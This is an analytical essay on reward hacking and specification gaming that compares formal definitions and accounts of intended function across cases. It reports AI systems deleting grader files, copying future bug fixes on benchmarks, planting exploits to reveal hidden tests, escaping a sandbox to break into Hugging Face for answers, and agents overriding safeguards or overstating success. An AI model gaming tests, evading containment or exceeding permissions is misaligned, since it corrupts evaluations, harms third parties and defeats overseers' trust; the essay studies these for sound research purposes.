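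The two failures can also occur together. Shah and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which researchers trained AI systems in settings that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. The flattery came from a flawed specification, while the tampering shows that the systems applied what they had learned to a new situation.

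### When a reward is hackable

Specification gaming also has formal definitions, which compare two rewards. The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises, and the *true reward* is the score that would express what the designers want. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) are the average total proxy reward and true reward that policy π earns.

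Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Suppose the proxy reward in the block task is 1 whenever the red block's bottom face ends up high enough, whether the arm stacks the block or flips it. Suppose also that flipping succeeds on 95% of attempts and stacking on 60%, and that only a stack has true value.

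| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Always try to stack | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always try to flip | 0.95 | 0 |

An arm that switches from stacking to flipping gains 0.35 on the proxy and loses 0.60 of true reward, so the pair is hackable. Nothing in training discourages the switch. The switch can also be gradual. Each 10% of stacking attempts that the arm replaces with flips raises the proxy by 0.035 and lowers the true reward by 0.06.

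Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies are safe from this. Two kinds obviously are. A proxy that gives every policy the same score can't favour a worse policy, but it also gives the system nothing to learn from. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is also safe, but it is equivalent to the true reward. They proved that no other proxy is safe if the system may use any policy whose choices depend only on the current situation, including policies that randomize between actions. The proof covers settings with finitely many situations and actions. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

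The block task shows why mixtures of policies cause so many problems. Suppose a customer wants blocks turned over, so only a flip has true value. The true rewards of the three policies are now 0 for doing nothing, 0 for stacking and 0.95 for flipping. The proxy wrongly rewards stacking, but switching between these three policies never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the arm instead mixes policies, flipping half the time and otherwise doing nothing, its proxy and true rewards are both 0.475. If it flips on 10% of attempts and tries to stack on the rest, its proxy reward is 0.635 but its true reward is only 0.095. Switching from the first mixture to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

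A finite list of policies leaves more room for safe proxies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the list contains at least two policies that behave differently, every true reward has at least one safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable. If it rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would be better off with two clean rooms. Leaving things out of the proxy is harmless only if they matter less together than any one thing that remains.

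Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never find the policies that cause the problem. An agent learning to wash dishes might in principle earn a low proxy reward by solving climate change instead, but that possibility is not a practical concern. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

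The definition therefore classifies pairs of rewards rather than solutions. An arm trained on the hackable proxy above may still learn to stack, and then nothing is wrong with its solution. Judging a particular arm's solution requires a different definition.

### Doing worse than a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a definition, objecting that hardly any realistic proxy passes Skalse and colleagues' test. They argue that a definition should also exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Training an arm on the *negative* of the true reward would make its performance collapse, but nobody would call that hacking. They also want a definition to set a threshold, because a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hacked one.

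They meet both demands with a *base policy*, a reference way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy:

r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true) / σ_true], with r > 0

Here σ stands for the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

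J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the vehicles' average speed and the true reward was based on total commuting time. Higher speeds ordinarily go with shorter commutes, but cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while drivers behind the blocking cars waited indefinitely. The trained policy's median true reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the base policy.

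For the block task, return to the original version, in which only stacks have value, and let the base policy try to stack on 90% of attempts and flip on the other 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, count only the final position of the blocks. In 1,000 attempts, the arm produces:

- 540 stacks, which earn 1 on both scores;
- 95 flips, which earn 1 on the proxy and 0 of true reward;
- 365 failures, which earn nothing.

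The bottom-face reward is a reasonable proxy because its correlation with the true reward is about 0.82. The proxy reward averages 0.635 and the true reward averages 0.54. If training then produces an arm that always flips, its proxy reward rises to 0.95 but its true reward falls to 0, below the 0.54 average, so this is reward hacking.

This judgement does not depend on whether the solution is surprising. If training produced an arm that stacked blocks in some bizarre way and succeeded on 80% of attempts, it would earn a true reward of 0.80 and would not count as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, however, penalises the system for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. This worked well in the traffic simulation, where the best version scored −1,150, but it could discourage a strange and excellent way of stacking along with the flip.

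Whether a policy counts as hacking also depends on the choice of base policy. Suppose an arm flips on 90% of attempts and tries to stack on 10%, for a true reward of 0.06. It is hacking relative to the base policy above, but not relative to a clumsy arm that stacks on 1% of attempts and never earns the proxy reward in any other way, because 0.06 is more than 0.01. If the base policy never stacks, the true reward doesn't vary, so the correlation is undefined and the definition can't be applied. Researchers whose first arms had all failed to stack would be in this position.

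Laidlaw and colleagues justify their threshold by pointing out that a designer might be better off using the base policy if the optimised policy does worse. That is a sensible test of whether optimising the proxy was worthwhile, but it doesn't determine whether a given solution was unintended. The arm flips the block on 90% of attempts whichever base policy we compare it with, and each flip still leaves the block on the table.

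### Where the true reward comes from

All of these calculations depend on the assumption about what has true value. Changing that assumption can change the verdict on switching from stacking to flipping, even if the arm's behaviour and the proxy stay the same.

| What has true value | True reward for stacking | True reward for flipping | What happens when the arm switches to flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
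| A stack | 0.60 | 0 | The proxy rises and the true reward falls |
| A block turned over | 0 | 0.95 | Both rise |
| Any way of earning the proxy reward | 0.60 | 0.95 | Both rise |

The last row might describe a researcher who only wants to know whether the learning algorithm can find a reward. Neither definition determines which row is correct. Skalse and colleagues' definition is symmetric, so a hackable pair is still hackable if the two rewards are swapped, and the definition doesn't identify which one is the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the rewards differently, but only after somebody has labelled them. They describe the true reward as unknown and as underlying the designer's intent.

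To run experiments, they had to supply a true reward anyway. In the traffic simulation they chose commuting time. For language models, they used a large reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, as the true reward, and a smaller, less robust one as the proxy. They didn't train a language model directly on the large reward model because they had found that, with enough optimisation, a language model could hack it too. The "true" reward in that experiment was therefore also a stand-in for what people wanted.

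A true reward can also become a proxy. Skalse and colleagues treat a reward that exactly describes a narrow task as a proxy for broad human values, and their theorem implies that the pair is hackable. For example, a reward for finished stacks is the true reward compared with a reward for raising the bottom face. But if the researchers also want the arm not to smash the table, the reward for stacks is a proxy, and an arm that stacks violently can hack it.

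Replacing the reward with a longer written specification would only postpone the question. Floridi and colleagues say that engineers can check an algorithm against its specification, but must check the specification against something else, such as their own intentions.

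## How the accounts judge documented cases

Outsiders can compare a specification with what its authors wanted only if the authors have described both. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes both for CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game.

### A boat that circled for points

Most CoastRunners players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the game's score as its reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

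The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI called the behaviour harmless and amusing in a game, but warned that researchers often have to use imperfect proxies because they can't capture exactly what they want.

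Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps towards the real goal, like those Popov and colleagues gave for reaching and grasping the brick. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward adds points for each gain in some measure of progress and subtracts the same number when that gain is lost. Ignoring discounting, a boat that went round in a circle would end up with nothing under such a reward, but CoastRunners awarded points for the same three targets on every lap.

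The description doesn't quite fit, because the points were the game's own score, not something OpenAI had added to help the agent learn. The people who designed the reward therefore didn't train the agent. The game's makers may have been happy for players to chase points, and a person who circled the lagoon to set a record would hardly be misusing the game. But OpenAI made the agent, and had put CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games before discovering the problem. That is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the agent to race, and by that standard circling was unintended. The agent also meets Baker's conditions for a malfunction, since finishing the course is possible and OpenAI ran the agent in the same game it was trained on.

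The weight updates favoured circling, so if training sets the standard, the agent succeeded. A defender of selection history could appeal instead to the longer history of racing games. People have presumably kept making them because players enjoy racing, which would give their scores the function of rewarding good racing, whatever OpenAI had in mind. One remedy OpenAI proposed relies on a similar idea. Researchers would train a system on many similar games and have it infer a "common sense" reward for the new one, which might favour finishing because that is the goal of a typical racing game. OpenAI conceded that the inference could be wrong if the new game differed from the others in an important way.

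Laidlaw and colleagues' definition probably also classifies the circling as reward hacking, with human play as the base policy and finishing the race as the true reward. The definition applies only if human players who scored more points also tended to finish better. That seems likely because the targets lie along the route, but OpenAI reported only the 20% difference, not this correlation.

### A robot on its elbows and a program that deleted its targets

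Most people would call the boat a failure. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) chose 32 anecdotes of both success and failure from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by variation and selection. They sorted the anecdotes into groups. Some involve a badly specified goal, some involve an exploited bug, and others are "legitimate solutions" that went beyond what the experimenters had expected.

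One of the legitimate solutions comes from Cully and colleagues, who wanted a six-legged robot to adapt to damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. Before any damage occurred, an algorithm called MAP-Elites searched in simulation for many different gaits that the robot could use later. It described each gait by six numbers, the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait for every combination. The researchers thought the robot couldn't walk with all six numbers at zero, but the algorithm found a way. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

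The team accepted the gait after watching a video of it, so their approval might be hindsight. The design of the search is better evidence of what they intended. They had chosen foot contact to get varied gaits, and that aim doesn't rule out walking on elbows. The program also ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation, so that it would measure the settled gait and not the robot's starting position. This gave the robot time to turn over.

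The elbow gait is a problem for the view that an intention covers only what the designers had in mind. They expected that entry to stay empty, so on this view they had no intention that the gait could fulfil. If an intention instead covers what they would have endorsed after a full description, judged by their original aims, the gait was intended. It also counts as intended under the plan of use, which was to supply gaits for a damaged robot. However, Lehman and colleagues describe elbow-walking only in simulation, so whether it would help a real robot with six broken feet is an open question.

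Another robot in the collection got round a restriction, but Lehman and colleagues put it among the exploited bugs. Researchers had used the same algorithm to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they stopped the gripper from opening or closing and expected the arm to push the box about clumsily. Instead, the arm hit the box in just the right way to force the gripper open, then gripped the box firmly and carried it. According to Lehman and colleagues, this undermined the experimenters' intent.

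The two robots' solutions seem equally ingenious. The best explanation for the different labels is that the restrictions had different purposes. Foot contact was used to sort gaits, whereas the researchers had disabled the gripper to prevent grasping. Someone who wanted robot arms to work with broken grippers would have welcomed the second result.

GenProg, a program-repair system, provides a much clearer example of an exploit. It breeds variants of a faulty program and keeps those that do best on a set of tests. In one project, the researchers scored each variant by how close its output was to the correct output, which they had stored in text files. After several generations, many obviously broken variants suddenly had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and without the correct output to compare against, the scoring program gave perfect scores to that variant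 and all its competitors. The researchers treated this as a loophole. Lehman and colleagues report that in this and similar cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs.

Millikan's definition of a direct function applies more easily here than to weight updates, because breeding copies programs. Deleting the files earned a perfect score, but it earned the same score for every competitor, so it gave the variant responsible no advantage. Millikan's definition requires a contrast with items that lack the feature, so the deletion was not the variant's function. Earlier variants had reproduced because their output came closer to the correct output. Their descendants' function is therefore to produce correct output, and the variant that deleted the files failed to do so.

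This verdict depends on an incidental detail of the scoring. In another experiment, the tests checked whether a program's output was in sorted order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. It passed because an empty list counts as sorted. The trick did not help variants that still sorted badly, so selection did favour it. On the selection account, the program that returned an empty list was working properly and the one that deleted the files was not, although users would have been equally dissatisfied with both.

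### Bug fixes from the future

In each failure so far, the result was useless to the people who had asked for it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, coding agents instead produced good repairs, but they used a method that the benchmark's designers had tried to block.

The research group Epoch AI explains that an agent receives the code from before the repair and a description of the bug, then writes a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests. One set failed because of the bug and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. OpenAI, which organised the human review behind the "Verified" version, notes that the agent cannot see the tests.

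Software projects keep a record of every change to their code. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, users of the benchmark discovered in 2025 that agents were searching this record and finding information about later versions of the code. Some of the copies that agents received still contained the change that had fixed the bug. The benchmark's maintainers had written a program to remove later changes and believed it worked. They called the leak a bug and patched it. They estimated that it affected a tiny fraction of runs, but they based this on a quick preliminary search, so the scale of the problem in 2025 is uncertain.

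Cursor, which makes a coding tool, produced firmer figures for a later model when it audited runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max on coding benchmarks. In 9% of the runs, the model searched the bundled history for the future fix and extracted it. In 57%, it found the published fix on the web and copied it nearly word for word.

Nothing is wrong with a patch obtained this way, since the project's own programmers wrote it and it fixes the bug. In Gabriel and colleagues' terms, the agent is functioning improperly rather than malfunctioning.

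The agent's method is unintended only because the task is a test. A programmer at work who learns that a newer version already fixes a bug should normally use that fix, and so should an agent doing the same job. Reading *earlier* changes is ordinary practice both at work and in a test, since it helps a programmer understand how the bug arose. But a test of repair skill stands in for bugs that nobody has fixed yet, which have no later fix to copy. The same agent therefore has two plans of use, work and testing, and looking up the fix is proper only in the first.

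The benchmark is a separate artifact, and the leak was a defect in it. The benchmark's function is to measure how well agents repair bugs, and it couldn't do this for a task that included the answer. Every copy of the task had the same flaw, so the flaw was a design error.

The formal definitions of reward hacking can't be applied until somebody decides whether a copied repair has true value. Suppose an agent repairs 60 out of 100 bugs by its own work. After more training, it passes the tests on 80, having worked out 50 of the repairs itself and copied the other 30.

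| What has true value | Before | After | Change in the proxy | Change in the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any correct patch | 60 | 80 | +20 | +20 |
| Only a patch that the agent worked out | 60 | 50 | +20 | −10 |

The agent has improved by the first standard, but by the second its proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair, as Skalse and colleagues define it. The mathematics permits the second standard because a reward can depend on the agent's actions as well as on the final patch, but the reason for choosing that standard comes from the purpose of the test.

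### A proof that a computer checked

Mathematics is a useful control because a mathematical task may place almost no conditions on how it is solved. Mathematicians who want to know whether a conjecture is true will accept any valid proof of it, however strange. An account of function that classified such a proof as unintended would be flawed.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves may focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the model proved the conjecture in every dimension. The crucial step was constructing a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and the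 next day completed a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It then published both.

The specification in this case is the statement to prove and the rules of valid inference, and the proof satisfies both. Nobody at OpenAI needed to have the auxiliary equation in mind for the proof to be what they wanted. The plan of use, finding out whether the conjecture is true, also succeeded. On the selection account, the proof also counts as intended, as long as training rewarded valid proofs.

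The control is limited because Lean checks a proof against a formal statement but can't determine whether that statement expresses the original problem. On the same day, OpenAI announced another result, about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between elementary particles. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed.

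If the submission had failed those tests, the proof would have resembled the flipped block, satisfying the statement as written but leaving the announced problem unsolved. The same question arises whenever systems produce proofs in bulk. OpenAI released results on 372 problems on 6 October, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also reported that 27% of the results solved special cases. Proving a special case is legitimate progress, and would be a failure only if somebody presented the proof as a solution of the whole problem.

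A proof of exactly the right statement may still disappoint mathematicians. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians weren't learning much from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* likewise calls the October manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

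An obscure proof arguably achieves the purpose of its task, although the people who set the task had a further purpose, understanding, that is still unfulfilled. The proof settles the question that mathematicians asked, and they can go on to study it, whereas a flipped block does nothing towards building a stack. It therefore seems too strong to call the proof unintended because the purpose of mathematics is understanding. Houkes and Vermaas likewise exclude a designer's wider ambitions from an artifact's function.

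### The break-in at Hugging Face

The last case is the most serious, and it happened during a test built partly to prevent such incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models it was testing for cybersecurity skills had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

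In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

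The break-in didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating in an easier way. But some had read in a public description of the test that the grader also checked whether an agent had used the right weakness. The agents continued for days to meet this condition, which OpenAI's own grader didn't check.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It counts the search for answers as reward hacking and compares it with the CoastRunners boat. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It is also making more use of graders that judge how an agent completes a task as well as whether it does. These graders also reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

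On the intention account, the break-in was clearly unintended. OpenAI had isolated the agents in advance, which is strong evidence that it didn't want them to reach other companies' systems. The break-in was also unintended under the plan of use, because the plan was to measure the agents' skill inside a closed environment, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to anything else. Attacking software was the agents' task, so the break-in was unintended because of its target rather than the kind of action.

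This failure is harder to classify. Nobody at OpenAI had directed the agents at Hugging Face, so it wasn't misuse in the ordinary sense, though the plan relied on barriers that did not hold. Failing to solve a task that has no solution is not a malfunction under Baker's conditions. Floridi and colleagues' notion of a misfunction, an avoidable harmful side effect, fits the harm to Hugging Face better. Some evidence suggests that the harm was avoidable. OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

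OpenAI's comparison of the agents with the boat is only partly right. By circling, the boat scored 20% higher than human players. The agents' earlier cheating was also specification gaming, because obtaining the answer by a shortcut raised the score without showing the skill being tested. The later break-in did not raise the score. An agent that already had the answer and then helped break into Hugging Face scored the same as one that stopped, but the outcome was much worse. Skalse and colleagues' definition requires the proxy reward to rise, so the comparison between those two agents is not an example of hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition could still classify the agents' whole policy as reward hacking, but only after somebody had decided how heavily to count the harm against the true reward.

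The selection account's verdict on the incident has to stay open because it depends on what training had favoured. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the incident. Even if it did, it isn't clear whether breaking into another company's systems is part of the trait that training reinforced or goes well beyond it.

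Applying the specification account requires knowing exactly what the agents were told, but OpenAI's summary describes the task without quoting the instructions. The grader accepted the agents' answers, and the environment was meant to stop them from reaching the internet. If the instructions limited the agents to the software in front of them, the break-in violated the specification as well as its purpose. Otherwise, a defender of the written specification has to treat the failed barriers as part of what OpenAI specified, even though they were only a technical obstacle.

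### The verdicts compared

The table below compares the versions of the accounts that can be used to judge whether a behaviour was unintended. "Intentions" means what the designers would endorse if given a full description of the behaviour, judged by the aims they had when they set the task. "Training" means the effects that selection favoured while the system developed. "Use plan" means the plan people were relying on when they ran the system, and "specification" means the reward, tests and instructions as implemented. Cummins's causal roles have no column because they can be used to explain all seven behaviours but not to classify any of them as faulty.

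| Case | Intentions | Training | Use plan | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped block | Unintended | Intended | Unintended | Intended |
| Circling boat | Unintended | Intended | Unintended | Intended |
| Walking on elbows | Intended | Intended | Intended | Intended |
| Deleted target files | Unintended | Unintended | Unintended | Intended |
| Copied bug fix | Unintended in a test | Undecided | Improper in a test, proper at work | Intended |
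| Local smoothing proof | Intended | Intended, if training rewarded valid proofs | Intended | Intended |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Unintended | Undecided | Unintended | Undecided |

The flipped block and the circling boat both count as intended behaviour if the standard is whatever scored or shaped them, because the reward favoured both. Defenders of selection history can avoid this result by appealing to derived functions, and defenders of the specification can appeal to the ideal specification instead of the implemented one. Both responses give the right verdict, but only by bringing in what the designers wanted.

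The appeal to the history of racing games is a more independent repair because it doesn't rely on OpenAI's aims. But it can be used only for an established kind of thing with a known history, so it can't help with the first stacking arm.

The selection-history and specification accounts give different verdicts on the deleted files. The specification column records only that the program received full marks. The selection account is meant to explain why some variants reproduced more than others, and a score that every variant gets can't explain that. The specification account has a good defence here. The target files were part of the specification, so the variant that deleted them destroyed part of the specification rather than satisfying it. This defence doesn't depend on what anyone hoped the program would do, only on which files belong to the specification, and files that define the correct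 output surely do.

The same defence fails for the copied bug fix. An agent that reads the history leaves the code, the tests and the history as they were, then submits a patch that passes. Objecting to this requires an added condition on how the agent finds the fix, such as "use nothing written after the bug report". The maintainers in effect added that condition when they removed the later changes, but an agent that found the fix before then had broken no rule in the implemented specification. The verdict under training is "undecided" because the audits show what agents did during tests, not whether looking up answers had earned them rewards in training. If it had, the lookup would be acceptable under the selection account, as the flip is.

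All four accounts agree about the elbow gait and the proof, so those cases don't help us choose between them. The boat case mostly repeats the lesson of the block case, but it shows that the pattern wasn't limited to one experiment. The copied fix is more informative because people have reason to object even though the patch is good, and an account that looks only at results can't explain that objection.

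The intention and use-plan columns differ only over the copied fix, and even there they agree once we specify that the agent is taking a test. This agreement is weak evidence that the two accounts are equivalent, because in nearly all the cases the people who designed the task also ran the system, so they had little reason to want one thing and tell users another. The flattering assistant would be a better test if the company that offered it as a source of accurate answers had privately wanted the flattery. The two accounts would then disagree about whether the flattery was intended.

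## Whose purpose counts when designer, evaluator and user differ

When several parties rely on the same system, one output can serve one party's purpose and defeat another's. Krakovna and colleagues describe this in reinforcement learning, where people who develop algorithms want agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. These developers use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve difficult tasks, and Krakovna and colleagues think it doesn't matter in that context whether the agent exploits a loophole. From this point of view, the flipped block is a good sign because the arm found a new way to reach its objective, but it is a failure for people who want blocks stacked.

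These verdicts are compatible because one is about the learning algorithm and the other is about the controller. But the developer may be too generous, since a high Atari score achieved through a bug in one game is poor evidence that the algorithm would solve other difficult tasks. Whether a loophole matters to a tester depends on what the tester wants to learn from the result.

### The evaluator's purpose

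NIST's *Background*, a 2025 introduction to cheating on evaluations, judges cheating by the evaluator's intent. A model can cheat without breaking any explicit rule, and NIST doesn't try to establish whether the model understood, or should have understood, what the task implied. NIST uses this standard because an unintended solution can mean the test isn't measuring what the evaluator thinks it is, so the results may not carry over to situations outside the test. Unintended solutions also make comparisons between models unfair. If two models are equally good at repairing software and only one uses a loophole, the model that solved the task as intended gets the lower score.

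CAISI says that a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". By this definition, a solution isn't cheating merely because the evaluator dislikes it. In CAISI's internal version of the benchmark CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to attack a server through a specific known security flaw. In at least 4.80% of the logs, an agent passed by crashing the server with a generic attack instead. A real attacker who wanted the server offline might be satisfied, but a crash doesn't show that the agent can exploit the flaw.

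Evaluators can misapply their own standard. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that the AI models that review transcripts also receive information about the intended solution, such as the patch that fixed a bug. This helps them recognise a copied answer. But a reviewer who treated every departure from that patch as cheating would confuse the solution the evaluator had in mind with what the evaluator wanted to measure.

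The opposite mistake is to approve a solution that defeats the purpose. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It hovered between the object and the camera instead, and the person judging it approved because it seemed to have succeeded. That approval did not change the purpose of the task, which was to grasp the object.

Other evaluators define cheating differently. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and the model uses it as a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. METR (2026) includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. All these definitions cover flagrant cases, such as when GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal METR's hidden tests. They could differ on whether an agent cheats when it finds the answer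 in a place nobody had thought to forbid. By NIST's standard, this is cheating if it spoils the measurement, whereas AISI would first have to decide whether the place was outside the task's scope.

NIST reasons that the evaluator's intent matters because other people will use the score to predict how a model performs elsewhere. That intent therefore determines what counts as cheating in the test, but not what a company should want from an agent at work.

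### The provider's purpose

European law starts with the purpose intended by the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a system's *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

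Both definitions concern how people or other systems use an AI system, not the solutions it finds. Suppose a hospital buys a program for drawing up nurses' rotas, and the program fills every shift by assigning some to a nurse who has retired. The hospital followed the instructions, so this isn't misuse. The rota counts against the program's *performance*, which the Act defines as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A strange rota that worked would count as good performance, even if the provider had never imagined it.

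If the hospital instead used the rotas to decide which nurses to dismiss, it would be using the program outside its intended purpose. This would be foreseeable misuse if the provider could reasonably have expected it. The Act's test of foreseeability therefore applies to how the hospital uses the program, and a bad rota counts as poor performance even if nobody foresaw it.

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) explains that under the draft law, providers didn't have to consider risks from unforeseeable misuse, so they were responsible only for risks they could control. An unexpected output during ordinary use is different because the provider chose to offer the system for that use, even though it may not control each output.

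*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a static intended purpose doesn't suit AI agents, which find new, unprogrammed paths to an objective. But a purpose can stay the same while the paths change. AlphaGo's purpose was to win at Go both before and after it played Move 37. The objection is stronger when it concerns responsibility, because if an agent combines models and tools from several companies, it may be unclear which company is the provider and whose documents state the purpose.

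A provider can't determine a system's purpose just by declaring it. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude uses that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it.

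Like Houkes and Vermaas, the Commission looks at what the provider communicates, so a company's private hopes for its assistant's flattery don't count. Under the guidelines, the provider's role and obligations can pass to a business that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

People can still disagree about a purpose that the provider has written down. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a dispute over two systems that identify people at airports. Both come from the same vendor and are equally accurate, but one is faster and much more expensive. The authorities say the two are the same for their intended use, because passengers have to queue anyway. The vendor says the speed makes the faster system a substantially different product. Ferrario recommends that providers state intended purposes precisely enough for others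 to test.

The Act would not settle the laboratory cases, because the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

### The user's purpose

Most people who use an AI agent neither built it nor want to measure it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. The most common label is "overeagerness", with 1,566 incidents (43.4%), while only 217 (6.0%) are labeled "reward hacking". An incident can have several labels, but even with no overlap, "reward hacking", "metric spoofing" (87 incidents) and "test tampering" (45) would cover at most 349 incidents, less than a quarter of the total for overeagerness.

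An overeager agent does what the user asked but overrides permissions or safeguards on the way, like the agent that freed up storage by deleting another team's file. Users complain about this more than about gaming, probably because they can easily notice a missing file but often don't know that a test or grader has a loophole.

These figures don't show how often either problem occurs. People choose which incidents to post about, and the published figures draw on GitHub issues and two discussion sites, Hacker News and LessWrong, whose users aren't typical of the public. A language model assigned the labels, and the collectors describe the incidents as reports, not verified events. The label "other misalignment" applies to 43.1% of incidents, so much of what users complained about falls outside the named categories.

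The percentages also don't show that overeagerness and reward hacking have different causes. The collectors' essay, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, groups overeagerness with reward hacking. It argues that models learned in training that finishing a task earns more reward than leaving it unfinished to respect a safeguard. If that's right, the difference in percentages reflects what different users noticed.

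To estimate how often agents misbehave, researchers need sessions that were not chosen because an agent misbehaved. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, examines 8,600 real transcripts for agents that overstate their success or weaken monitoring. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reports that nearly 2% of the transcripts from a public dataset contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

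Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used the user's reaction as the standard for misalignment. They studied 20,574 coding sessions and counted an episode only if the developer corrected the agent or objected. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, the agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.33%, misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%, and went beyond the stated scope in 10.20%. In one case, a developer wanted a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Developers often object to how an agent works, even when its work would achieve the result they asked for.

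Tang and colleagues also found that a language model can apply its own standard instead of the user's. The model that extracted the episodes sometimes flagged behaviour as inappropriate when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. It also recorded agent failures without enough evidence in the logs. A second round of checking kept only 53.9% of the 29,896 records. The labels in the collection of 3,607 incidents could contain similar errors.

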